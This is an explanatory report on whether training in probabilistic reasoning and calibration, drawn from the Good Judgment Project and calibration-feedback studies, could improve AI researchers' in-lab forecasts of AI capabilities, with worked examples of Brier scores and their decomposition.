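# Can training in probabilistic reasoning improve AI researchers' forecasts of AI capabilities?

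## What makes a capability forecast good, and what can be trained?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. Much of the work is answering questions like "How likely is our next model to score at least 80% on this benchmark by 30 June?" (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems to compare progress over time.) The answer "70%" is a probability forecast, a number for how likely a clearly defined outcome is by a stated date. "It should do pretty well" is not a probability forecast, because no result on 30 June could show it to be wrong.

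AI companies need numerical forecasts of capabilities because some preparations have to start before a model is finished. It can take months to tighten security, design tests for dangerous abilities and build the safeguards that a company's safety framework requires for a given capability. A company can decide when to start this work using an in-lab forecast, meaning its own staff's judgment about what its coming models will be able to do.

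Psychologists and statisticians have tried for decades to make probability forecasts more accurate, mostly with people who predict politics, weather or medical results. No controlled trial appears to have tested forecasting training on AI researchers who predict AI capabilities, so the evidence for or against such training has to come from those other fields and from how past AI forecasts turned out.

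### Scoring a forecast

One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe a question that forecasters in their group, the Good Judgment Project, received in September 2011. The question was whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20% and went lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and everyone's score on the question was terrible. Yet 20% was a reasonable place to start, because it was roughly how often such events had occurred in past four-month periods. Events that deserve a 20% forecast happen one time in five, so only a long run of forecasts can separate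 skill from luck.

The 20% came from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. The frequency of the outcome in those cases, called the base rate, gives a starting estimate. For the benchmark question, the reference class might be the gains that the developer's earlier models made on comparable tests.

The usual measure for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

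Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. When Brier proposed the measure for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), one worry was that forecasters would learn to play whatever scoring system their employer adopted. Suppose a researcher privately believes the chance is 70% but reports some number q. The expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q², which equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)² and is smallest when q is 0.7. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises it from 0.21 to 0.25. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the honest answer would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and "100%" only 0.30, so the researcher would have a reason to exaggerate. A scoring rule is proper if nobody can expect to gain by misreporting a belief. *Strictly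 Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule strictly proper if the honest forecast is the only one with the best expected score. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but himself". The rule doesn't remove incentives outside the score, so a researcher whose budget depends on sounding optimistic still has a reason to misreport.

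Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and they are easy to confuse. Brier's original adds the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not happen", so it counts every error on a yes-or-no question twice and runs from 0 to 2. The geopolitical tournament studies use this version. The medical studies count the error once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always saying 50% scores 0.5 on the tournament scale and 0.25 on the medical one, and saying 90% for something that fails to happen scores 1.62 or 0.81. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the average tournament participant scored 0.30, against 0.53 for someone who spread the probability evenly over the options (above 0.5 because some questions had more than two). A reader who took that 0.30 for a score on the medical scale would wrongly conclude that the participants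 did worse than always saying 50%.

Even on one scale, scores are directly comparable only when the forecasts are for the same questions. Rain is easier to predict in a desert city than in one with changeable weather, so a forecaster in the desert will score better without being a better forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery urge considerable care when comparing scores across different sets of questions. A lab needs the same care when checking whether this year's forecasts of its models are better than last year's.

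Some capability questions are about a quantity, such as the next model's score on a benchmark. A forecaster can answer with a 90% interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, is only a partial measure of quality, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the true value but is useless. Gneiting and Raftery propose a scoring rule for intervals that accounts for width as well as coverage.

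### Two ways to be wrong

A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Mellers and colleagues describe calibration as appropriate humility and resolution as appropriate decisiveness. A person can have either skill without the other. For example, if half of all milestones are reached, someone who says 50% every time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

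Suppose a researcher forecasts 100 AI milestones. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance, and 35 of those happen. She gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 of those happen. She has some ability to tell which milestones are likelier, because the ones she favoured happened more than twice as often as the rest. But her Brier score, on the 0 to 1 scale, is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time. She is overconfident, meaning that her probabilities are closer to 0% and 100% than her accuracy justifies. If she had said 70% instead of 90% and 30% instead of 10%, her score would have improved to 0.21.

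Statisticians make this exact by splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To compute the calibration error, we group forecasts that gave the same probability. The error is the squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. The gap is 0.2 in both groups (90% against 70%, and 10% against 30%), so the calibration error is 0.04. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Both 70% and 30% are 0.2 from 50%, so resolution is also 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events, and is the overall share that happened times the share that did not, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Her score is therefore 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, because the calibration error from her overconfidence cancels the resolution she gained from her knowledge.

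| Forecasts of the 100 milestones | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% and 10%; 35 and 15 happen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same beliefs, restated as 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 90% and 10% from a better-informed forecaster; 45 and 5 happen | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the calibration error equals the improvement a forecaster would get by replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency of the events given that probability. In the example, this lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.21, so calibration training can improve the score by at most 0.04. To go below 0.21, the researcher must better distinguish the milestones that will be reached from those that won't, as the forecaster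 in the last row does, and that takes better knowledge or better reasoning. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows more generally that being better informed improves the resolution term of any proper score.

A study in medicine found forecasters similar to the invented researcher. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of clinical trials to forecast their own projects. As a group, the leaders showed discrimination, the medical term for something close to resolution, when forecasting whether a trial would succeed on its main measure. A trial that succeeded had about a 76% chance of having a higher forecast than one that did not. Their Brier score was still 0.25, and by the study's figures, miscalibration accounted for about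 0.06 of that.

Their forecasts of whether data collection would finish on time were far worse. On average they gave a 72% chance, but only 13% of the trials finished on time. The leaders scored 0.52. They would have scored 0.14 by forecasting 27% for every trial, which was the on-time rate among thousands of trials registered in the same years. They could barely tell the punctual trials from the late ones, so recalibrating their forecasts would have made them only about as accurate as a good base rate. Only 17% of the leaders the team approached replied, and people running a drug trial may err in different directions from people training a model. But the leaders were experts forecasting their own work, as staff in an AI lab would be.

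### Cautions for AI questions

Splitting a score needs more data than a lab is likely to have. The researcher could restate 90% as 70% only because the results were already known, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that a split computed from past forecasts overstates what recalibration could achieve. Chance alone also produces some apparent calibration error. With 50 forecasts in each group, a perfectly calibrated person who says 70% and 30% would show an error of about 0.004 on average, which is negligible. With five in each group, the average error is 0.042, as large as the whole effect in the example, so ten resolved questions are too few to distinguish overconfidence from bad luck.

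The standard decomposition of the Brier score is also harder to interpret when the questions are mixed. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that it suits repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain or no rain. The share of questions that resolve yes is meaningful for rain forecasts, but much less so for a list that runs from benchmark scores to release dates, where the wording of each question decides which outcome counts as yes.

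The split above compares a forecaster with someone who always states the overall frequency. Siegert calls this a poor baseline when the data have a pattern that anyone could extend. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures, the measured resolution fell by almost half when he compared the forecasts with a simple projection from the previous year's temperature instead of the long-run average. AI benchmark scores mostly rise, so a researcher who predicts that they will keep rising deserves credit only for how much the prediction improves on a line drawn through past results.

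### Three remedies

Attempts to improve forecasts fall into three families, and they work on different parts of the score.

Instruction in reasoning principles teaches people how to arrive at a forecast. Mellers and colleagues tested a module of about 45 minutes that taught forecasters to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources, extend trends over time, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and favouring evidence for what they already believe. For the benchmark question, this would mean looking up the gains of earlier models before considering what is special about the new one. Instruction can in principle improve both calibration and resolution, because using base rates changes a person's forecasts on some questions relative to others.

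In calibration practice with feedback, people repeatedly state probabilities, find out what happened, and adjust. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) tried a short version in which cancer specialists predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned their accuracy before forecasting trials still under way. With enough practice of this kind, the overconfident researcher could learn that events she gives a 90% chance happen 70% of the time, but her score alone would not tell her which of her 50 favourites would fail.

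Team structure determines who forecasts together and what they see of one another's work. Mellers and colleagues compared people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see the spread of others' forecasts, and people who argued in teams. Independent forecasters cannot share what they know, but their errors are unrelated and so tend to cancel in a pooled forecast (one that combines several people's forecasts, for example by taking the median). Team members can share knowledge but risk all drifting towards the same mistake. Organisers can also choose whether to fill a team with superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, usually from the top 2% of a large tournament, or with domain experts, who have professional knowledge of the subject but not necessarily a good forecasting record. Putting superforecasters together may produce better forecasts, but part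 of the gain comes from selecting them, and a lab would not get that part by training its existing staff.

Knowing more and stating it better are harder to separate than the worked example suggests. *Bias, Information, Noise*, an analysis of four years of tournament data, divides forecasting skill differently, into bias (errors that lean one way), information, and noise (scatter in people's judgments that is unrelated to the event). If the researcher's number depends partly on her mood or on the last demonstration she saw, she will put some milestones in the wrong group of 50, and her resolution will suffer although her knowledge is unchanged. A routine that made her approach every question in the same way could recover some of that resolution without teaching her anything new about AI.

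Experiments do not always test these remedies separately either. In the geopolitical tournament, all forecasters, trained or not, could see their own Brier scores, and people in teams had extra lessons on how to run a good team. Comparing trained and untrained forecasters there measures how much training adds to feedback. Training may have a different effect on people who have never had a forecast scored.

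For an AI lab, all three remedies also depend on transfer, which means that a trained skill carries over to a task or field the training did not cover. A course built around elections and border clashes would have to change how a researcher forecasts benchmark results, in a field where the researcher already has strong opinions and the reference class may be five or six earlier models.

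## Does an hour of probability training improve forecasts?

The largest experiment on forecasting training took place during four forecasting tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. Between 2011 and 2015, five university-based groups competed in these tournaments to predict world events. The Good Judgment Project won, and it also ran experiments on its volunteers during the tournaments. In the training experiment, randomly chosen volunteers took a course in probabilistic reasoning that lasted less than an hour.

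The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 12% better than the untrained volunteers' in all four seasons. But volunteers chose which questions to answer and when. A 2024 reanalysis found that the benefit of training shrinks, disappears or reverses when a statistical model accounts for those choices. The dispute matters to an AI lab because its staff would usually have to answer questions set by their managers, by a fixed date.

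### How the experiment worked

Anyone with a bachelor's degree could join after about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first two seasons, most volunteers were American men, the average age was 36, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The organisers randomly chose which volunteers would take the course. If volunteers had chosen for themselves, the course might have attracted people who were keen on forecasting and would have done well without it.

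Each season lasted eight to ten months and had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental ballistic missile by a certain date. Questions stayed open for about three months on average. Volunteers chose which questions to forecast and could revise their probabilities at any time. Each forecast was scored daily until the volunteer changed it or the question closed, and the volunteer's score for the question was the average of the daily scores. Volunteers earned up to $250 a season for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and could see how they ranked.

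Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, analysed all four seasons. They compared each volunteer's score on a question with the average score on that question, so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. They left out anyone who had answered 30 questions or fewer that season.

This cutoff may have undone some of the benefit of random assignment. Mellers and colleagues found that trained volunteers attempted fewer questions than untrained ones in the first season, so the cutoff could have removed more trained volunteers, perhaps the less committed ones. Each experimental group began that season with about 177 people on average, but 152 untrained volunteers passed the cutoff, compared with only 119 and 113 in the two groups that took a course. The cutoff can't explain the whole result, though. Mellers and colleagues included nearly all of the 1,593 volunteers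 who gave probabilities in their first-season analysis, and they too found that training helped.

### What the course taught

In the first season, the project tested two courses. Probability training covered reference classes, averaging, and statistical models. Scenario training, which was closer to what intelligence analysts already learned, taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes, and think through the best and worst cases. The organisers merged the two courses for the second season. In the third, they expanded the merged course into a module called CHAMPS KNOW, an acronym for ten lessons, six on probabilistic reasoning and four on politics.

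C stands for comparison classes, the module's name for reference classes. H is for hunting for the right information. A is for adjusting a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence. M covers the uses and weaknesses of mathematical and statistical models. P is for post-mortem analysis, which means reviewing a resolved question to find out what went right or wrong. S at first meant selecting the right questions to answer, those on which the forecaster has an advantage over other people. For the fourth season, the organisers changed it to selecting the right level of effort for each question.

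A researcher forecasting whether the next model will reach 80% on a benchmark could use most of this training. She would check how much earlier models improved, ask colleagues for any early test results, fit a trend without relying on it too much, revise her forecast as the model trains, and compare it with the result afterwards.

The political lessons are harder to apply to AI. They are to know the power players and their preferences (K), consider the norms and procedures of institutions (N), seek out other perspectives (O), and leave room for wildcards such as accidents (W). These might help predict when a company will release a model, but they are less useful for predicting how the model will score.

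### Four seasons of results

The table gives the average Brier scores that Chang and colleagues report, on the 0 to 2 scale.

| Season | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 152 (same group) | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, merged course | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
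| 3, CHAMPS KNOW | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, CHAMPS KNOW | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper by Chang and colleagues contains two inconsistencies that could mislead a reader. Its abstract gives the gains as 6 to 11%, but its results show 12% for the second season. Its text also swaps the two groups when describing the fourth season, which makes the trained volunteers look worse. The paper's summary table has them in the order shown here, and a separate regression for that season also shows that training improved scores.

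On yes-or-no questions, a 10% gain is roughly what someone who is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time would achieve by becoming about 74.5% confident and right that often. Their score would fall from 0.42 to 0.38. The gain is also small compared with the differences between individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, the reported averages and spreads imply that a randomly chosen trained volunteer would beat a randomly chosen untrained one between 58% and 66% of the time, depending on the season.

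However, few other things the project measured improved forecasts as much as the course did. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), estimated that the course helped about as much as an extra 1.5 standard deviations of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chang and colleagues found no consistent sign that it helped only weaker or only stronger reasoners, which is mildly encouraging for a lab whose staff would mostly score well on reasoning tests.

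Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved both parts of the score, calibration and resolution, in the first two seasons. But training did not help on every question. On the question about a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea, the trained teams did worse than the untrained people working alone, scoring 1.44 against 1.31. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained volunteers may have relied more on the base rate and lowered their forecasts faster as the deadline approached, which would have worsened their score when the unlikely event happened.

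Chang and colleagues found that the effect lasted through a season, with the trained group ahead at both the beginning and the end. But trained volunteers who returned went back into the training group, so the experiment does not show how long the effect of a single hour of training would last without a repeat.

Results for newcomers are less certain than the headline figures. In the second, third and fourth seasons, new volunteers who took the course did 10%, 3% and 7% better than those who did not. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, partly because the groups were small, with as few as 44 people. Among returning volunteers, the gains were 13% in the second season and 9% in the third. Taking the course twice may help, or the people who returned may have been the most willing to use it.

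A season of making forecasts and seeing the scores did not measurably help forecasters who had no training. Untrained returnees scored the same as untrained newcomers in the second season (0.39) and slightly worse in the third (0.36 against 0.33). The comparison slightly understates any benefit of experience, because the project had moved the top 2% of each group into superforecaster teams.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the course's content, because the untrained volunteers received no course, rather than an equally long one on something irrelevant. Any hour of instruction might make people take the task more seriously. The two first-season courses had different content but similar results, as one would expect if this explained much of the effect. But both courses warned about biases in judging probabilities, which could also explain the similarity. And in their larger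 first-season sample, which included people working in teams, Mellers and colleagues found probability training significantly better than scenario training.

### Which lessons went with accuracy

In the fourth season, when trained volunteers explained a forecast, the organisers asked them to tick which of the ten lessons they had used. The volunteers wrote 6,714 explanations and ticked at least one lesson for 69% of them. Chang and colleagues then compared the average accuracy of the forecasts for which each lesson was ticked. These averages are standardised scores, so the rows can be compared with each other but not with the season averages above.

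| Lesson cited | Explanations | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select questions or effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
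| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| No box ticked (trained) | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained volunteers | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Forecasts that cited comparison classes were the most accurate by a wide margin, although volunteers cited them in fewer than one explanation in ten. When Chang and colleagues tested all ten lessons together, only comparison classes were associated with significantly better scores. Post-mortems and other perspectives were associated with worse scores. Excluding those two, the remaining lessons on probability were associated with accuracy as a group, but the political lessons were not.

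This evidence is much weaker than the comparison between trained and untrained volunteers, because nobody assigned the lessons at random. Post-mortems were linked to bad scores probably because people usually carry them out after a forecast has gone wrong. Something similar may explain part of the good result for comparison classes, since skilled forecasters may think of base rates more often and also be more accurate for other reasons. The analysis also treats every explanation as independent, although one volunteer could write dozens, and this makes the differences look more certain than they are.

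Trained volunteers did slightly better when they ticked no box (0.37) than when they cited any lesson (0.42), so ticking a box was not in itself a sign of accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that only comparison classes matter, because they designed the lessons to work together and the experiment couldn't separate their effects. Separating them would require giving different lessons to different groups.

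### How the course may have worked

Trained volunteers returned to the same question more often than untrained ones. They made 1.58 forecasts per question in the first season, against 1.35 for the untrained, and 4.27 against 1.90 in the third. But they did not make more forecasts in total, and in the fourth season they reported spending about as long on the task (3.7 hours a week, against 4.1 for the untrained).

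Forecasters who revise a forecast can use news that arrived after their first attempt, so revising could explain part of the gain. Chang and colleagues write in their discussion that it did in three of the four seasons, but their results support this only for the first and third, and only narrowly for the third.

Atanasov and colleagues studied how often, and by how much, 515 volunteers revised their forecasts. The volunteers worked alone and had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions. A volunteer who went from 25% to 45% and later to 9%, for example, took steps of 20 and 36 points, or 28 on average. The average for the whole group was 20 points. Trained volunteers revised 15% more often than untrained ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.075), and their steps were 12% smaller, a difference less likely to be chance (p = 0.012). By the study's estimates, more frequent revision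 accounts for 17% of the benefit of training and smaller steps for 29%. Both estimates are rough, with a range that includes zero for frequency and runs from 9% to 55% for step size. They also depend on comparing people with different revision habits, because the project randomly assigned only the training.

Small revisions were mainly a sign of a good first forecast, because a person who starts close to the right answer has less need to move. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the volunteers' final forecasts as if every revision had been smaller, accuracy fell. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved it very slightly. The link between small revisions and accuracy is therefore not a reason for a lab to tell its researchers to revise in small steps. The course may have improved first forecasts by teaching people to begin with a base rate. People who revised often were no more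 accurate than others at the start, but became more accurate than them later.

The pattern may also depend on how information arrives. Political questions tend to develop through many small signs, such as a new poll or a shift in an economic indicator. Atanasov and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in a field like drug trials, where information comes out in a few large pieces. AI capabilities may be more like drug trials. A forecaster who changes a forecast by only a few percentage points when the first test results for a new model come in may be ignoring most of the available information.

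### The dispute over choice and timing

Forecasters can get good scores without being good at forecasting if they wait before making their forecasts. In the first season, untrained volunteers who worked alone scored 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on forecasts made in its last week, according to Mellers and colleagues. The difference, 0.13, is about three times the benefit of training. The tournament's scoring rules reduced the advantage of waiting, but did not remove it, by giving volunteers who joined a question late their group's average score for the days they had missed. Volunteers can also improve their scores by choosing questions on subjects they know better than others do, even when the analysis compares people on the same question.

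In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argued that these choices had distorted the project's conclusions. They reanalysed the first two seasons with item response theory, a method from educational testing. A pupil who gets 15 out of 20 hard questions right may be more able than one who gets 18 out of 20 easy ones right, so the method estimates question difficulty and pupil ability together. Members of the Good Judgment Project, including Mellers and the project's other leader, Philip Tetlock, had already applied the method to the tournament's forecasts in *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017). Hauenstein and colleagues estimated a forecaster's ability separately from two strategic tendencies, one in choosing questions and one in timing forecasts.

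In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank after adjusting for factors such as which questions volunteers answered and when, and in some cases disappeared or reversed. A reversal for training would mean that trained volunteers had slightly less ability than untrained ones, and scored better because of which questions they answered and when.

Mellers and colleagues had already checked for part of this in 2014, and found that training still had a significant effect in both seasons after they adjusted for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. The two analyses reach different conclusions from the same data, but they adjust for different things and use different measures. Mellers and colleagues looked at Brier scores, while Hauenstein and colleagues looked at an ability they inferred from a model.

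Any adjustment of this kind can mislead, because the course may have influenced the choices volunteers made after it. Suppose the course persuades mediocre forecasters to revise often, as only the best untrained forecasters do. If an analyst then compares only people who revise often, the trained group will contain more mediocre forecasters than the untrained group. Training will appear harmful even if it helped everyone who took it. It is unknown whether this explains the reversals, but because it might, they don't prove that the course made people worse forecasters.

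Mellers objects on different grounds in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, arguing that question choice and timing are "not bugs but features", because an accurate forecaster has to know which questions are worth answering and when there is enough evidence to commit. On this view, a course that improves those skills makes people better forecasters.

The course added a lesson on selecting the right questions in the third season, then changed it to a lesson on effort in the fourth. Some of the third season's 6% gain could therefore come from volunteers who followed the advice and avoided questions they were bad at. Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed earlier seasons, so any effect of training on question choice in those years was a by-product.

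Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues to settle the matter. The researchers would vary training and teamwork, and every participant would forecast every question within the same period. Neither side would then need a model to adjust for differences in which questions people answered and when. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School lists the experiment as a funded proposal, but no results appear to be public yet.

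### When someone else sets the questions

Suppose a lab asks ten researchers for the probability that its next model will pass a given test by 30 June, and wants all the answers by Friday. The researchers can't choose which questions to answer or when to answer them. If Hauenstein and colleagues are right, the course will improve their forecasts little or not at all. Even if Mellers is right, the improvement may be smaller than the full 6 to 12%, because part of what trained volunteers learned may have been how to choose questions and when to forecast, which wouldn't help these researchers.

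The benefit most likely to carry over to a lab is a better first estimate. Among volunteers working alone, trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones even in a question's first week, when they had little chance to gain by waiting or revising. Their scores were 0.40 against 0.44 in the first season and 0.42 against 0.46 in the second (lower is better). These are the most relevant published scores for a lab, but they are not conclusive. The volunteers still chose which questions to answer, and the first-week effect was not statistically significant in the second season, when trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. The main results also don't include a version that scores only each person's first answer, as a forum comment titled *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* points out.

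A lab could also give its researchers some of the freedom that the volunteers had. It could keep questions open and invite revisions, so that frequent updating could improve accuracy. It could let people decline questions outside their expertise, or ask them which ones they think they can answer best. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, examined whether such choices help measure a forecaster's ability beyond what scores alone show. If they do, a lab could use them to decide whose forecasts to weight more heavily. It would then have to judge the course by the accuracy of the whole process, because individual scores would again depend on people's choices as well as their skill.

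All of this evidence comes from politics and economics. Kokotajlo (2019) reviewed it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and noted that most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. A lab's questions about its next model often fall within that range. Kokotajlo is more concerned that the tournament does not directly show whether reference classes work for advanced AI, which may have few similar past cases. He still recommends using them far more than people naturally do, partly because the tournament's questions were varied and people who did well on some tended to do well on others. That is a reasonable argument for trying the course in a lab, but it could lower Brier scores by anywhere from nothing to about a tenth.

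## Do calibration exercises improve judgment or only lower confidence?

The Good Judgment Project's course mostly taught people how to reason about a forecast. A calibration exercise is simpler, because people just answer quiz questions, state how confident they are, find out how often they were right, and repeat. Their confidence on the quiz usually moves closer to their accuracy. But much of the improvement seems to come from people becoming less confident in general, which helps those who were overconfident and can make everyone else's calibration worse.

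### How the exercise works

Most exercises use two kinds of question. In the first, the person judges whether a statement such as "Mars is farther away from Earth than Venus" is true or false and gives a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. In the second, they estimate a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range they are 90% sure contains it. They check their results after 20 questions of each kind. If their confidence on the true/false questions averaged 80%, they should have about 16 right. About 18 of their 20 ranges should contain the true value.

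In an example from *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, people who are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% confident can learn to say 65% instead. General knowledge questions are convenient for practice because the answers are already known, so a person can learn from hundreds of them in a few hours, whereas forecasts about real events may take months to resolve.

A commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research adds two techniques for finding the right probability. In one, the equivalent-bet test, people compare a bet on their own judgment with a bet on a wheel. Suppose a researcher says there is a 90% chance that her lab's next model will score at least 80% on a benchmark. Game A pays her $1,000 if the model does. Game B pays her $1,000 if a wheel lands on its winning part, which covers 90% of the wheel. If she prefers Game B, she is less than 90% sure, so she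 lowers her probability. If she prefers Game A, she raises it. She then resizes the winning part to match and chooses again, repeating this until she has no preference.

For a 90% interval, she tests each end separately. The interval leaves a 5% chance on each side, so she should be 95% sure that the true score is above the lower end. She compares a bet on that with a wheel that pays 95% of the time. This time she keeps the probability fixed and moves the lower end until she has no preference between the two.

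The other technique in the course is the premortem, which comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. The researcher makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, explains why it might be, and revises it. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might realise that they know little about the city and widen their interval. The equivalent-bet test can raise or lower confidence, but the premortem will mostly lower it, because the researcher looks only for reasons to doubt the estimate.

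### What practice taught people in early experiments

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a 1958 experiment by Joe and Pauline Adams in which people decided whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Fourteen people saw their calibration results after each of five sessions. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 48%, while the gap grew by 36% among six people who received no such feedback.

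Adams and Adams (1961), in *Realism of confidence judgments*, then tested whether calibration skill carries over to new tasks. They had people estimate the share of blue dots in a pattern, judge whether general statements were true, and lift weights blindfolded. On the fifth day, everyone judged word pairs. The eight people who had received calibration feedback on the other tasks were better calibrated on the word pairs than the eight who had not. This shows that some of the skill can carry over, but the experiment was small, and it tested people within a week on another quick judgment with a known answer.

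Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found narrower transfer from a more intensive experiment. They gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. People learned a great deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, describe the tasks that benefited as similar to the trained one and the others as dissimilar. They report that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the lack of transfer to people's failure to connect the new task with what they had practised.

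People learned quickly, so a busy lab may get most of the benefit of ten sessions from one long one. The speed also suggests that they learned something simple, such as that their stated probabilities were too high.

In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) used art slides to test whether feedback teaches anything more. They asked 84 students who knew little about art history to judge which of two periods each of 100 works came from, then randomly divided them into three groups. One group received a few minutes of individual feedback on their calibration, including advice against extreme probabilities. Another heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students then judged 100 new slides, half of them hard and half easy.

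| Before → after | Calibration feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Correct answers, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score, hard slides (0 to 1) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

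Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence, but it did not make the students better at telling the periods apart, and it left them slightly underconfident on the easy slides. The lecture taught them to tell the periods apart but made them more overconfident on the easy slides. On the hard slides, only the lecture improved Brier scores significantly more than the unrelated task did. If AI researchers respond in the same way, learning more about a new model will improve their forecasts but make some of them overconfident, and calibration practice will correct that overconfidence but not make up for a lack of knowledge about the model.

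### The test on intelligence analysts

The most direct evidence on whether practice improves judgment or only lowers confidence comes from a test of the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, reported in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024). The analysts had about five years' experience on average, and almost three quarters had some background in statistics or probability. The online course took three to four hours and included 200 practice questions on general knowledge, with feedback after every test.

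The analysts took one test about a week before the course and another after it, usually within a few days. Each test had 20 true/false questions and 20 questions they answered with a 90% interval, all about the populations of large cities. Kelly and Mandel matched the two tests for difficulty or familiarity, using results from an earlier group. They had no control group, so they could not directly rule out that the analysts changed simply because they were taking a similar test a second time.

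The published averages imply that the share of the analysts' intervals containing the true value rose from roughly 40% to roughly 70%, still well short of 90%. On the true/false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it.

| | 90% intervals | True/false questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error before the course | Overconfident | Underconfident |
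| Size of the error after the course | Much smaller (d = 1.05) | Slightly larger (d = 0.22, p = 0.076) |
| Shift towards less confidence | Large (d = 1.17) | Small to moderate (d = 0.37, p = 0.003) |

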